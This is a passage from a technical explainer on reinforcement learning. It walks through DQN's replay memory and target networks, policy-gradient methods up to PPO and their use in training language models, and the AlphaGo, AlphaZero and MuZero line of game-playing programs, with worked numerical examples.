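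The agent stores its latest million steps in a replay memory and trains on small random samples from it. Without the memory, consecutive updates would come from nearly identical frames. An agent that spent a minute on the left of the screen would adjust all its weights to suit the left and lose some of what it had learned about the right. Sampling from the memory mixes old and new situations and lets the agent learn from each step more than once.

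The agent also keeps a second copy of the network, the target network, to calculate the targets. In training, it reduces the average of

[r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²,

where θ stands for the current weights and θ⁻ for the older weights in the copy. After every 10,000 updates, the agent copies the current weights into the target network. In between, the targets don't move when the estimates do.

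In the two-state example, if the agent used a target network and refreshed it every 100 updates, w would grow by a factor of only 1.8 over those 100 updates, instead of 2,200. It would still grow after every refresh, so a target network slows this kind of divergence but does not stop it. A replay memory that also held steps out of the second state would stop it.

DQN scored higher than the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. To compare it with people, Mnih and colleagues set random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%, and DQN reached more than 75% on 29 games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball round the back. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, it did no better than random play.

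The team also trained versions without the replay memory, the target network or both. These runs were shorter, at 10 million frames, and the table gives the best average score each version reached.

| Game | Both | Replay memory only | Target network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

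The replay memory made by far the larger difference in Breakout, while in Seaquest the agent needed both. Replacing the deep network with a linear one cut the Breakout score to 3.0. The table reports each version's best result, so it doesn't show how often a run collapsed afterwards.

### More data, larger networks and longer tasks

Language models tend to improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, but for years value-based methods did not. *Stop Regressing* (2024) notes that enlarging the network could make these methods worse. It found that larger networks worked better if they predicted which of many ranges a value falls in, instead of the value as a single number.

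The optimistic case comes from experiments on simulated robots. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, varied σ, the number of updates the agent makes per step of experience, on 12 tasks. The amount of experience needed to reach a given score followed

D = D_min + (β/σ)^α,

where D_min, β and α are constants fitted to the results (α is no longer the step size). If α were 0.5, for example, four times as many updates would halve the experience needed beyond the minimum. Fits to small runs predicted the needs of larger ones, provided the researchers lowered the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of stored steps in each update, as σ rose.

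Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, also varied the size of the network. With small networks, larger batches reduced the error on the training data but often increased it on steps held back for testing. Larger networks did better on both, whereas ordinary overfitting would get worse with size. To find the cause, the team trained an extra network only to copy the main network's targets. When the main network was small, the extra one also did badly on the held-back steps, whatever its own size, so the fault lay mostly in the targets. Their formula for the amount of experience needed had an average error of 10% on the settings used to fit it and 18% on settings outside that range.

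In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) reported much less encouraging results on longer tasks. Their agents learned offline, from a fixed record of behaviour, and could not try actions themselves. The four tasks included rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They tested four standard methods, one of which only imitated the record, on datasets of between 1 million and 1 billion steps. None of the methods solved all four tasks, all of them failed completely with the cubes, and performance often stopped improving well short of full success. A network with 591 million weights, 35 times the usual size, took eight days to train and helped only on some tasks. The data were probably not the cause, because the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data collected in the same way.

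Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks, and tested this on a simulated combination lock. The agent has to choose correctly between two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and one mistake sends it back to the start. Ordinary Q-learning with a network failed on much shorter locks than a version that looked 64 steps ahead. The two had similar temporal-difference errors, but the ordinary version's estimates were much further from the true values, especially in states far from the end.

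A small training error can hide a large error in value because one-step errors add up, as they did on the drive home from work. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect in long tasks. Suppose every estimate on a fixed path of 4,000 steps, without discounting, misses its target by 0.01. If the errors all have the same sign, the first estimate is off by 40. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, it is typically off by 0.01 × √4,000 ≈ 0.63. In both cases, the average squared error that training reduces is only 0.0001.

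The usual remedy is to add up the actual rewards over n steps before using an estimate:

target = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(sₙ).

With n = 64, a path of 4,000 steps has about 63 links instead of 4,000. This improved results on many of Park and colleagues' tasks. They also proposed SHARSA, a method that chooses intermediate goals as well as looking several steps ahead. One form of SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four.

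The drawback of looking ahead is that the n rewards reflect whatever the recorded agent did, including its mistakes. On the combination lock, Xu and colleagues found that a 64-step method's estimates were badly wrong even when only 12% of the recorded stretches contained a wrong action. Their own method follows the record only as long as the network rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, it succeeded 74% of the time after further practice, compared with 49% for a fixed eight-step method. Even so, 77% of its targets extended only one step ahead. The method seems to help by choosing which targets to extend further, although it depends on the network's own ranking of the actions.

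*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps one-step targets and adds a penalty when the estimates are inconsistent with the rewards on a longer stretch of the record. Performance improved with longer stretches, whereas larger batches for ordinary temporal-difference learning made no difference or made it worse. That fits Fu and colleagues' results for small networks, since the network size stayed fixed. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the penalty method succeeded 62% of the time.

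The optimistic and pessimistic papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and they share several authors. Rybkin and colleagues predict the resources needed to reach scores that their agents can attain, on tasks where the agents collect their own data. They did not test offline learning or very large networks. Park and colleagues chose tasks on which standard methods fail, and they concede that a much larger network with a lower learning rate might succeed. The evidence supports predictable improvement on fairly short tasks, but nobody has shown that size alone is enough on long ones.

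### Signs of a failing run

The training error is a poor guide to whether a run is working, so researchers also watch the value estimates. DQN limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and any higher estimate must be wrong. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) that the estimates in many Atari runs exceeded this limit, though they seldom grew without bound.

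Estimates can also be too high without being impossible. If the network values the starting state at 80 but the agent's discounted returns from there average 30, the agent is choosing actions based on rewards it doesn't get. Some gap is normal, since Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy while the agent still explores. A gap that widens as scores fall is a bad sign, and Double Q-learning often reduces the gap. But Rawat warns that an algorithm can also settle on a poor policy while its diagnostics look normal.

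Results can depend heavily on the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the random choices during training. If two methods each work in half of all runs and a researcher runs each once, there is a 50% chance that only one works, which makes it look much better than the other even though they are equally good. Xu and colleagues used five seeds for their main comparison but only one for a set of eight longer tasks, where their method averaged 82% and the better of two rivals 53%. Their method did at least as well as both rivals on every task, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the advantage is uncertain with only one seed.

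## Adjusting the policy directly

Q-learning agents choose actions by comparing estimated values, whereas MENACE's operator changed the probability of each move directly. Policy gradient methods also adjust probabilities directly. They change the weights of a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, so that actions that scored well become more probable.

Adjusting the policy directly helps when there are very many actions. To take the action with the highest value, an agent first has to find it. This is easy when the actions are four directions on a grid, but harder when a robot's motor can apply any force within a range. A policy network can instead output the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the agent draws the force. A language model also has many actions, since at every step it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, the words and fragments of words that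 make up its text.

The best policy may also be random. In rock paper scissors, a predictable player loses to anyone who notices the pattern, so the best policy is to choose each move with probability one third. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action can't follow that policy. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) adds that choosing actions by value makes behaviour change abruptly. If the estimates for two actions are 0.50 and 0.49, raising the lower one by 0.02 makes the agent switch actions. A small change in a policy network's weights changes the action probabilities only slightly.

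Sometimes the policy is easier to describe than the values. Peters and Bagnell note in *Policy Gradient Methods* that it often needs far fewer parameters. For example, the policy "turn the heating on below 19 degrees" needs only one number, while the value of each temperature depends on all future heating bills.

Direct adjustment also suits a model that already acts well. A language model trained to imitate human text gives a probability for every possible next token, so it is already a fairly good policy, but it contains no ready-made estimates of the reward each token will lead to.

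### Deriving the policy gradient

Write τ for a whole attempt, R(τ) for its return and p(τ) for its probability under a policy with weights θ. The expected return is

J = Σ p(τ)R(τ),

where the sum is over all possible attempts. Changing θ changes how probable each attempt is but not what it earns, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ R(τ)∇p(τ).

The agent can't add up every possible attempt. It can only sample some, so the sum has to become an average in which each attempt has weight p(τ). The derivative of a logarithm makes this possible. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, it follows that ∇p = p∇log p, and

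∇J = Σ p(τ)R(τ)∇log p(τ).

This is the average of R(τ)∇log p(τ) over attempts that the agent makes with its current policy.

The probability of an attempt is a product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ:

∇log p(τ) = Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ).

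Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to updates of this form:

θ ← θ + α(R − b) Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where α is the step size and b is a baseline, a number to compare the return with. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward.

The return appears only as a multiplier, so it doesn't have to be differentiable. It can come from the result of a chess game, a person's rating or a program that prints "pass" or "fail". The method doesn't require the environment's probabilities either, because their terms have a gradient of zero.

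### One update and its baseline

Suppose there is a single state with two actions, left and right. The network gives them numbers called logits, x and y, which determine the probabilities:

π(left) = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ).

Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The agent goes left and receives a reward of 1. The gradient of log π(left) is 1 − π(left) = 0.5 with respect to x and −π(right) = −0.5 with respect to y. With a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1, x moves to (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 and y moves to −0.25. The probability of going left rises from 0.5 to 0.622.

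Now suppose that going right always earns 0. The table gives the change in left's logit for three baselines.

| Baseline | Agent goes left, earns 1 | Agent goes right, earns 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | +5 | +0.25 |

The average update is the same in every row, but the variance differs. With a baseline of 0.5, the update is the same whichever way the agent goes, while a baseline of 10 produces large updates in opposite directions that cancel only over many attempts.

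The average never changes because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. The baseline's contribution to the expected update is proportional to

Σ π(a | s) b ∇log π(a | s) = b Σ ∇π(a | s) = b∇1 = 0.

This requires that b not depend on the action the agent took, though it may depend on the state.

A poor baseline can still do lasting harm. Suppose left earns 2 and right earns 1, and the agent goes right first. With no baseline, right's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731 because the reward was positive. The agent then tries left less often, and Williams warns that it may settle permanently on the worse action. With a baseline of 1.5, right's probability falls to 0.378 instead.

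Michie's running average of past results was a baseline of this kind. Williams reports that a similar average did best in Sutton's early simulations, but the theorem does not show which baseline to choose.

### Actors, critics and the advantage

A single average ignores the fact that some states are better than others, so it makes sense to use the value of the state as the baseline. The difference between an action's value and the state's value is the advantage:

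A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In the noughts-and-crosses position, the block has an advantage of 0.5 for an agent that picks among the three moves with equal probability, but 0 for one that always blocks. A good action therefore stops gaining probability once the agent normally takes it.

Actor-critic methods learn the state values alongside the policy. *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) describes a critic that learns values by temporal differences and an actor that adjusts the policy by gradient steps. After each action, the temporal-difference error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) corrects the critic's estimate for s and gives the actor an estimate of the action's advantage.

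That estimate is wrong if the critic is wrong. The actual return minus V(s) avoids the problem, because V(s) is only a baseline there, but it picks up the luck of every later step. Generalised advantage estimation is a compromise that combines the errors from successive steps:

A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the first error counts, and with λ = 1, the sum equals the return minus V(s). The errors on the drive home were 10, −5, 5, 3 and 0 minutes, so the delay at the office comes to 10 minutes with λ = 0, 13 with λ = 1 and about 9.1 with λ = 0.5. (Minutes are a cost, so the advantage is the negative of these figures.)

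### Proximal policy optimisation

The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's attempts. After one update, the recorded attempts come from an older policy, so strictly speaking the agent should discard them and act again. Using each batch of attempts for several updates would save data, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that this often leads to destructively large changes in the policy. Their method, PPO, limits the incentive for such changes.

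PPO starts from the probability ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

If an action's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, the new policy would take it 1.2 times as often, so its advantage counts 1.2 times. Maximising ρA alone would keep pushing the probability up for as long as training continued on the batch. PPO instead maximises the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A],

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 under the old policy.

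| Advantage | New probability | ρA | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | pushes it up |
| −1 | 0.35 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 0.65 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | pushes it down |

When an action has a positive advantage, the objective is flat once the action's probability passes 0.6, so this sample stops raising it. With a negative advantage, the sample stops lowering the probability once it drops below 0.4. If the probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates for other actions, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still corrects it.

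Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond a set range, but it doesn't prevent an update from doing so. In the two-action example, a single update raised left's probability from 0.5 to 0.622, a ratio of 1.24. PPO would have made the same update, because the ratio always starts at 1, where clipping has no effect. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, constrained the average change in the policy but required a more complicated calculation.

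Schulman and colleagues compared clipping, a penalty for changing the policy, and using neither on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that random play got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version of the penalty averaged 0.74, and using neither averaged −0.39. One task made that last average negative, and the team chose ε on these same tasks, so the results are stronger evidence for limiting policy changes than for choosing clipping over the penalty.

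PPO was tested on 49 Atari games. It had the highest average score over all of training in 30 of them, against 18 for ACER, an actor-critic method that learns from stored as well as new experience. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. So PPO learned faster, but ACER more often had the higher score at the end. PPO was attractive mainly because it needed only a few changes to an ordinary policy gradient program.

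### One score for a long chain of actions

REINFORCE gives every action in an attempt the same weight. If a language model writes a solution of 1,000 tokens and gets a sign wrong at token 400, a low score makes all 1,000 tokens less probable, including the correct steps before the mistake. Williams observed that the method spreads credit or blame "uniformly over all past times" and was not surprised that it was especially slow.

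Adjusting the policy directly works because the errors average out. Suppose an attempt consists of 1,000 choices between two equally likely actions, and only one of the choices affects the score, which is 1 if the agent gets it right and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1, each attempt moves every logit by 0.25. The logit for the choice that matters always moves toward the right action, while the others move in random directions, so one attempt isn't enough to tell them apart. Averaged over 100 attempts, the update is still 0.25 for the choice that matters but typically only about 0.025 for any other. A comment on the mistake could have identified the important choice after one attempt instead of 100.

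An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, removes some of the noise by replacing the total return with the return from that action onward. This leaves the expected update unchanged, but it doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models. Michie gave later moves more of the blame, but language-model developers almost always set the discount factor γ to 1, so a token's position doesn't affect its share of the blame.

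A critic can do better. If it estimates a 60% chance of a correct answer before the token with the sign error and 10% after it, that token gets an error of −0.5 and the tokens around it get errors near 0. But the critic has to learn to recognise the mistake from the same final scores, and if it can't, its estimates may add errors. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers have not established the best way to train a value function from a language model.

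### Why language models use policy gradients

In 1999 value-based methods seemed the better choice. Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than those methods and had attracted little attention. They added that a learned value function appeared essential for rapid learning.

| | Deep Q-network | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of data | learns repeatedly from old steps | uses each attempt once | uses each batch for a few updates |
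| Main threat to stability | estimates that grow or overrate actions | noisy updates | a poor critic or too many updates per batch |
| Networks in memory | value network and an older copy | policy | policy and critic |

Policy gradients have a theoretical advantage over Q-learning in stability. Sutton and colleagues proved that a version with suitable value estimates converges to a locally optimal policy, even when the policy is a neural network. Q-learning has no comparable guarantee. No small change would improve a locally optimal policy, but a much better one may exist.

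The weaknesses of policy gradients matter less for language models. Fresh data are easy to get, because the model can write as many answers as the developer has computing power for, and the "environment" does little more than add each token to the text. Generating the answers still takes considerable computation. Lambert says some reasoning answers run to between 10,000 and more than 100,000 tokens, and that developers often let the policy that writes the answers lag slightly behind the one in training so that no processors sit idle.

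Value-based learning, however, gets harder. Q-learning would have to take a maximum over tens of thousands of tokens, most of which the model has never tried at that point in the text, so overestimates would be hard to avoid. With one-step targets, a score at the end would move back one token at a time, as it did in the corridor, and small errors could add up over thousands of tokens. The network would also have to turn its logits, which describe what people tend to write, into estimates of future reward. A policy gradient can use the logits as they are and adjust the probability of every token in the answer after one score.

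These arguments are based on how the methods work, and a direct comparison on the same language model would be better evidence. Habit probably played a part too. Lambert recalls that many early projects built on PPO because ChatGPT was widely understood to have been trained with a variant of it.

PPO's memory use then became a reason to simplify it. Training on human preferences with PPO involves four models: the policy, the critic, a model that scores the answers, and a frozen copy of the original policy. The frozen copy is used to compute the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving too far from the original. The critic is usually about as large as the policy. With 7 billion weights at two bytes each, it takes up 14 GB, not counting the extra memory needed to train it.

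Developers can drop the critic by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each score with the average of the others. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has an advantage of 1 and each of the others has −1/3. This is REINFORCE with a different baseline for every prompt, and group-relative methods use nearly the same comparison. It works well for language models because they can restart from the same prompt, whereas a robot can seldom return to exactly the same state. Dropping the critic saves memory but makes credit assignment less precise, because every token in an answer again gets the same advantage.

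## Training chess and Go players with search and self-play

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. Deep Blue was very good at pursuing a goal but learned almost nothing. Its engineers, with help from grandmasters, wrote most of the formula that scored each position, and special chips searched for the line of play with the best score. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that the engineers also corrected the weights for positional features between games.

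MENACE, by contrast, learned from its results but never looked ahead. An agent can therefore use planning or learning alone. DeepMind's programs became the strongest of their time in chess and Go by combining the two. Planning produced better training data, and training on that data improved the planning.

### Looking ahead

Plaat traces Deep Blue's design, a search combined with an evaluation formula, to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The search assumes that each side picks its best move, a principle called minimax. Suppose Black's possible replies lead to positions scored +1 and 0 for White if White plays move X, and +3 and −2 if White plays move Y. Black would choose 0 after X and −2 after Y, so White should play X, even though Y could lead to the highest score. If the program examines X first, it can abandon Y as soon as it finds the reply worth −2, because Y is already worse than X. This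 shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program look much further ahead in the same time.

Chess programs kept this design for two more decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of Stockfish, an open-source program, that won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish scored each position with a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and it examined about 70 million positions per second. Other programmers had tried having their programs learn how to score positions. Giraffe, for example, trained a neural network by self-play and reached the level of an international master. But programs that used neural networks couldn't yet compete with those that used faster, hand-written formulas.

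Nobody managed to write a good formula for evaluating Go positions. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoided the need for one by playing many random games from a position and averaging the results. It also spent more time on moves that had done well so far, using upper-confidence rules like those for choosing among slot machines. Plaat recalls that deliberately skipping some moves seemed strange to researchers who had learned that a program must check every one. The method worked much better than minimax in Go, but programs then remained at the level of strong amateurs for years.

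### One step of the search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaces the random games with a neural network. For each position, the network gives a probability for every move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. The search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to examine and the value to judge the positions they lead to.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It repeatedly follows a path down the tree, and at each position it takes the move with the highest score. In the form that Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) use in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, the score is

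Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found after move a, and P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move. N(s) is the number of earlier visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of those visits that continued with move a, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that the search has seldom tried and to which the network gives a high probability.

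Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 16 times. Move A has a probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.10 and 12 visits. Move B has a probability of 0.3, an average value of 0.20 and 4 visits. The other moves have probabilities too low for any of them to be selected yet.

| | Score now | Score after B's next visit returns −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.10 + 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.285 | 0.10 + 0.6 × 4.12/13 = 0.290 |
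| Move B | 0.20 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.44 | 0.06 + 0.3 × 4.12/6 = 0.266 |

The search picks B and follows that line to a position it has not seen before, which the network evaluates. If the value is −0.5 for the player choosing between A and B, B's average falls to (4 × 0.20 − 0.5)/5 = 0.06, and the search tries A next. A's score has risen slightly, without any new information about A, because the position where the player makes that choice has had one more visit.

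Each value also changes the averages of the other moves on the path, with its sign reversed for the opponent's moves. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 of these simulations before every move. Each move's search probability is its share of the visits. A move that the network gave a high probability but that led to bad positions gets few visits, so the search probabilities are usually a better policy than the network's own.

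### The AlphaZero training loop

Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays games against itself and searches before every move. It records each position with its search probabilities π.
2. When a game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program attaches z to every position in the game, from the point of view of the player to move.
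3. The network trains on these records, and the new version plays the next games.

For a network with weights θ that gives a position the move probabilities p and the value v, the loss to minimise is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The third discourages large weights, and c is now a small constant that sets the strength of this penalty.

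Suppose the network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3, and valued the position at 0.1. The search then visited A 200 times and B 600 times, so π is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training reduces it by raising the value. The second term is −(0.25 log 0.6 + 0.75 log 0.3) ≈ 1.03. It would fall to about 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's, so training lowers A's probability and raises B's.

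This avoids much of the noise in REINFORCE, which penalizes every move in a lost game equally. AlphaZero's network gets a separate target for each position, with a probability for every legal move. The game's result affects the network's probabilities only indirectly, by improving the values that guide later searches. The value target is an actual result rather than another estimate, so AlphaZero also avoids bootstrapping, one of the three ingredients of the deadly triad.

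At first the network's outputs are close to random, but searching with them still helps because the search also reaches finished games, which the rules score exactly. Near the end of a game, the search can find a winning move without the network's help. The network learns to value the positions just before such wins, which makes the search useful a little earlier in the game. Repeating this extends the improvement back toward the opening, much as the goal's reward moved back along the corridor in Q-learning.

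AlphaZero could still repeat the same few openings. To prevent this, the program adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the current position, and in training it picks moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. In matches it plays the most visited move.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaZero was the third of four programs. Each relied on less human knowledge than the one before.

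| Program | Given in advance | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015) | rules and human games | Fan Hui, European Go champion | won 5–0 |
| AlphaGo (2016) | rules and human games | Lee Sedol, a top professional | won 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | rules | the AlphaGo that beat Lee | won 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2018) | rules | Stockfish, at chess | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| | | Elmo, at shogi (Japanese chess) | won 91.2% |
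| | | AlphaGo Zero, at Go | won 61% |
| MuZero (2019) | legal moves and results, but no rules for looking ahead | AlphaZero | about level at chess and shogi, slightly ahead at Go |

AlphaGo's first network learned from about 30 million positions in human games to predict the next move. A copy then played against other versions of itself and improved by REINFORCE until it beat the original in 80% of games. Another network learned from the improved copy's games to predict the winner. The search combined move probabilities with these predictions and the results of fast simulated games. The network that imitated people gave the search better move probabilities than the stronger copy did, perhaps because people consider a wider range of moves.

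Silver, Huang and colleagues report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. Fan Hui was the first professional to lose to a computer on a full-sized board. Experts had expected computers to need at least another ten years to reach that level. Lee Sedol played AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016, with two hours of thinking time per player.

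AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the simulated ones, merged the networks into one, and started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. It used 4 TPUs, Google's specialised neural network chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger version that trained for 40 days won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor that had beaten top professionals online.

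AlphaZero removed the features of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the board's symmetry to turn each position into eight for training, which doesn't work in chess because pawns only move forward. It had also predicted the probability of winning, whereas AlphaZero predicts an average result, so that draws count. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (December 2018), trained a separate network of the same design for each game. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, on 5,000 TPUs that generated games and 16 newer ones that trained the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 4 hours. In Go, it won 61% of its games against the AlphaGo Zero from the shorter training run, which doesn't show that it was better than the 40-day version.

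MuZero also learns the model it plans with. One network turns the position into a list of numbers, a second predicts how the list changes after a move and what reward follows, and a third predicts the move probabilities and value. The search uses only these predictions, which have to be accurate about rewards, values and good moves but don't have to reproduce the board. MuZero still played real games in which a program enforced the rules and supplied the legal moves for the current position. The same design learned to play Atari games without being given rules to search with.

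### What search, the network and human games each contribute

Tests on AlphaGo Zero separate the effect of its network from the effect of search. They use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. The full program was rated 5,185. When it played the move its network rated most probable, without searching, it was rated 3,055. The network alone was therefore a very strong player, rated slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui (3,144), but search added more than 2,000 points.

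Switching to a newer type of network, with connections that skip layers, also added about 600 points, and using a single network to predict both the moves and the value added about another 600.

To test the effect of human games, the team trained a network of the same design on them. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network, and at first it also played better, but the self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours of training. Imitating human games helped early on but later limited how well the network played. The comparison doesn't rule out starting with human games and continuing with self-play, as AlphaGo did.

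The type of search also seems to matter. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second in the 2018 tests, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. Silver and colleagues suggest in the first AlphaZero paper that averaging the evaluations of positions suits neural networks because their errors partly cancel. Suppose a move leads to 100 positions that are really worth 0, and the network's estimates are each wrong by 0.1, up or down at random. Their average is typically wrong by only 0.01, while their maximum is almost certainly 0.1. Minimax uses maximums and minimums instead of averages, so it can pass a single large error up to the current position. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by running AlphaZero's network in an alpha-beta search.

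### The two Stockfish matches

In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, 25 of them as White, and drew the other 72. The Chessprogramming wiki calls this a tremendous achievement but mentions criticism of the playing conditions and a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that both programs had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish is designed to save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones, so a fixed limit made that part of the program useless. It had 1 GB of memory for storing positions, which was too little for the 64 processor threads it was using. The version was a year old and had no opening book, which is a database of prepared first moves. DeepMind had published only ten of the games, so outsiders couldn't check most of them.

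The 2018 match answered most of these objections. It had 1,000 games, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the 2016 championship. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also won every match that Silver and colleagues played from common human openings, from the championship's own set of openings, and against a newer development version of Stockfish. Stockfish did better with an opening book but still lost that match. It won a substantial number of games when it had White, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), on Chess.com. Some of AlphaZero's losses in that match may be due to the random variation that the team added to its opening moves to avoid repeated games.

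The critics were right that the conditions mattered. AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, a lead of about 100 Elo points, but 57.5% in the fairer second match, a lead of about 52. The second result still left little doubt that AlphaZero was stronger.

AlphaZero and Stockfish are hard to compare on equal hardware, because AlphaZero was designed for neural-network chips that Stockfish couldn't use. But AlphaZero also won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so hardware could explain the result only if it gave AlphaZero more than a tenfold advantage.

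### Stronger engines since AlphaZero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so volunteers built their own versions. Leela Chess Zero began training in 2018 on self-play games from thousands of home computers, and in 2019 it beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final of the same computer championship.

Stockfish then adopted neural networks too. Yu Nasu had designed a small network for shogi programs. Each move changes only a few squares, so the network's first layer needs only a slight update, which makes it fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor. Stockfish 12 added such a network in 2020, and its developers reported that it won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against the previous version. In 2024 Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation. The networks had by then trained partly on Leela's games, so the strongest alpha-beta program owed some of its strength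 to self-play. Stockfish won the championship repeatedly after adopting neural networks, which suggests that AlphaZero's lasting advantage was its learned evaluation more than its type of search.

The leading open-source Go program is KataGo, which David Wu introduced in 2019. It needed about a fiftieth of the computing power of comparable earlier projects. One improvement is that its network also predicts which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game. Each game therefore gives the network 361 results to learn from, whereas AlphaZero's value output gets only a win or a loss.

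Self-play still takes a lot of computation. AlphaZero's Go training used 5,000 chips for 13 days, or about 1.5 million chip-hours. Much of that time goes on positions the program already evaluates well, because every game starts from an empty board. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) start some games from positions that the program misjudged. They measure the error at a position by averaging the squared difference between the search's values and the final result, from that position to the end of the game. If the values were 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6 in a game that the player lost, and a loss counts as −1, the measure is (1.8² + 1.5² + 0.4²)/3 ≈ 1.9. If the values had all been close to −1, it would be near 0.

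Across three games on small boards, this method gained an average of 77 Elo points over ordinary AlphaZero training. It also raised the win rate of a well-trained 9×9 Go program against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while further ordinary training brought no improvement.

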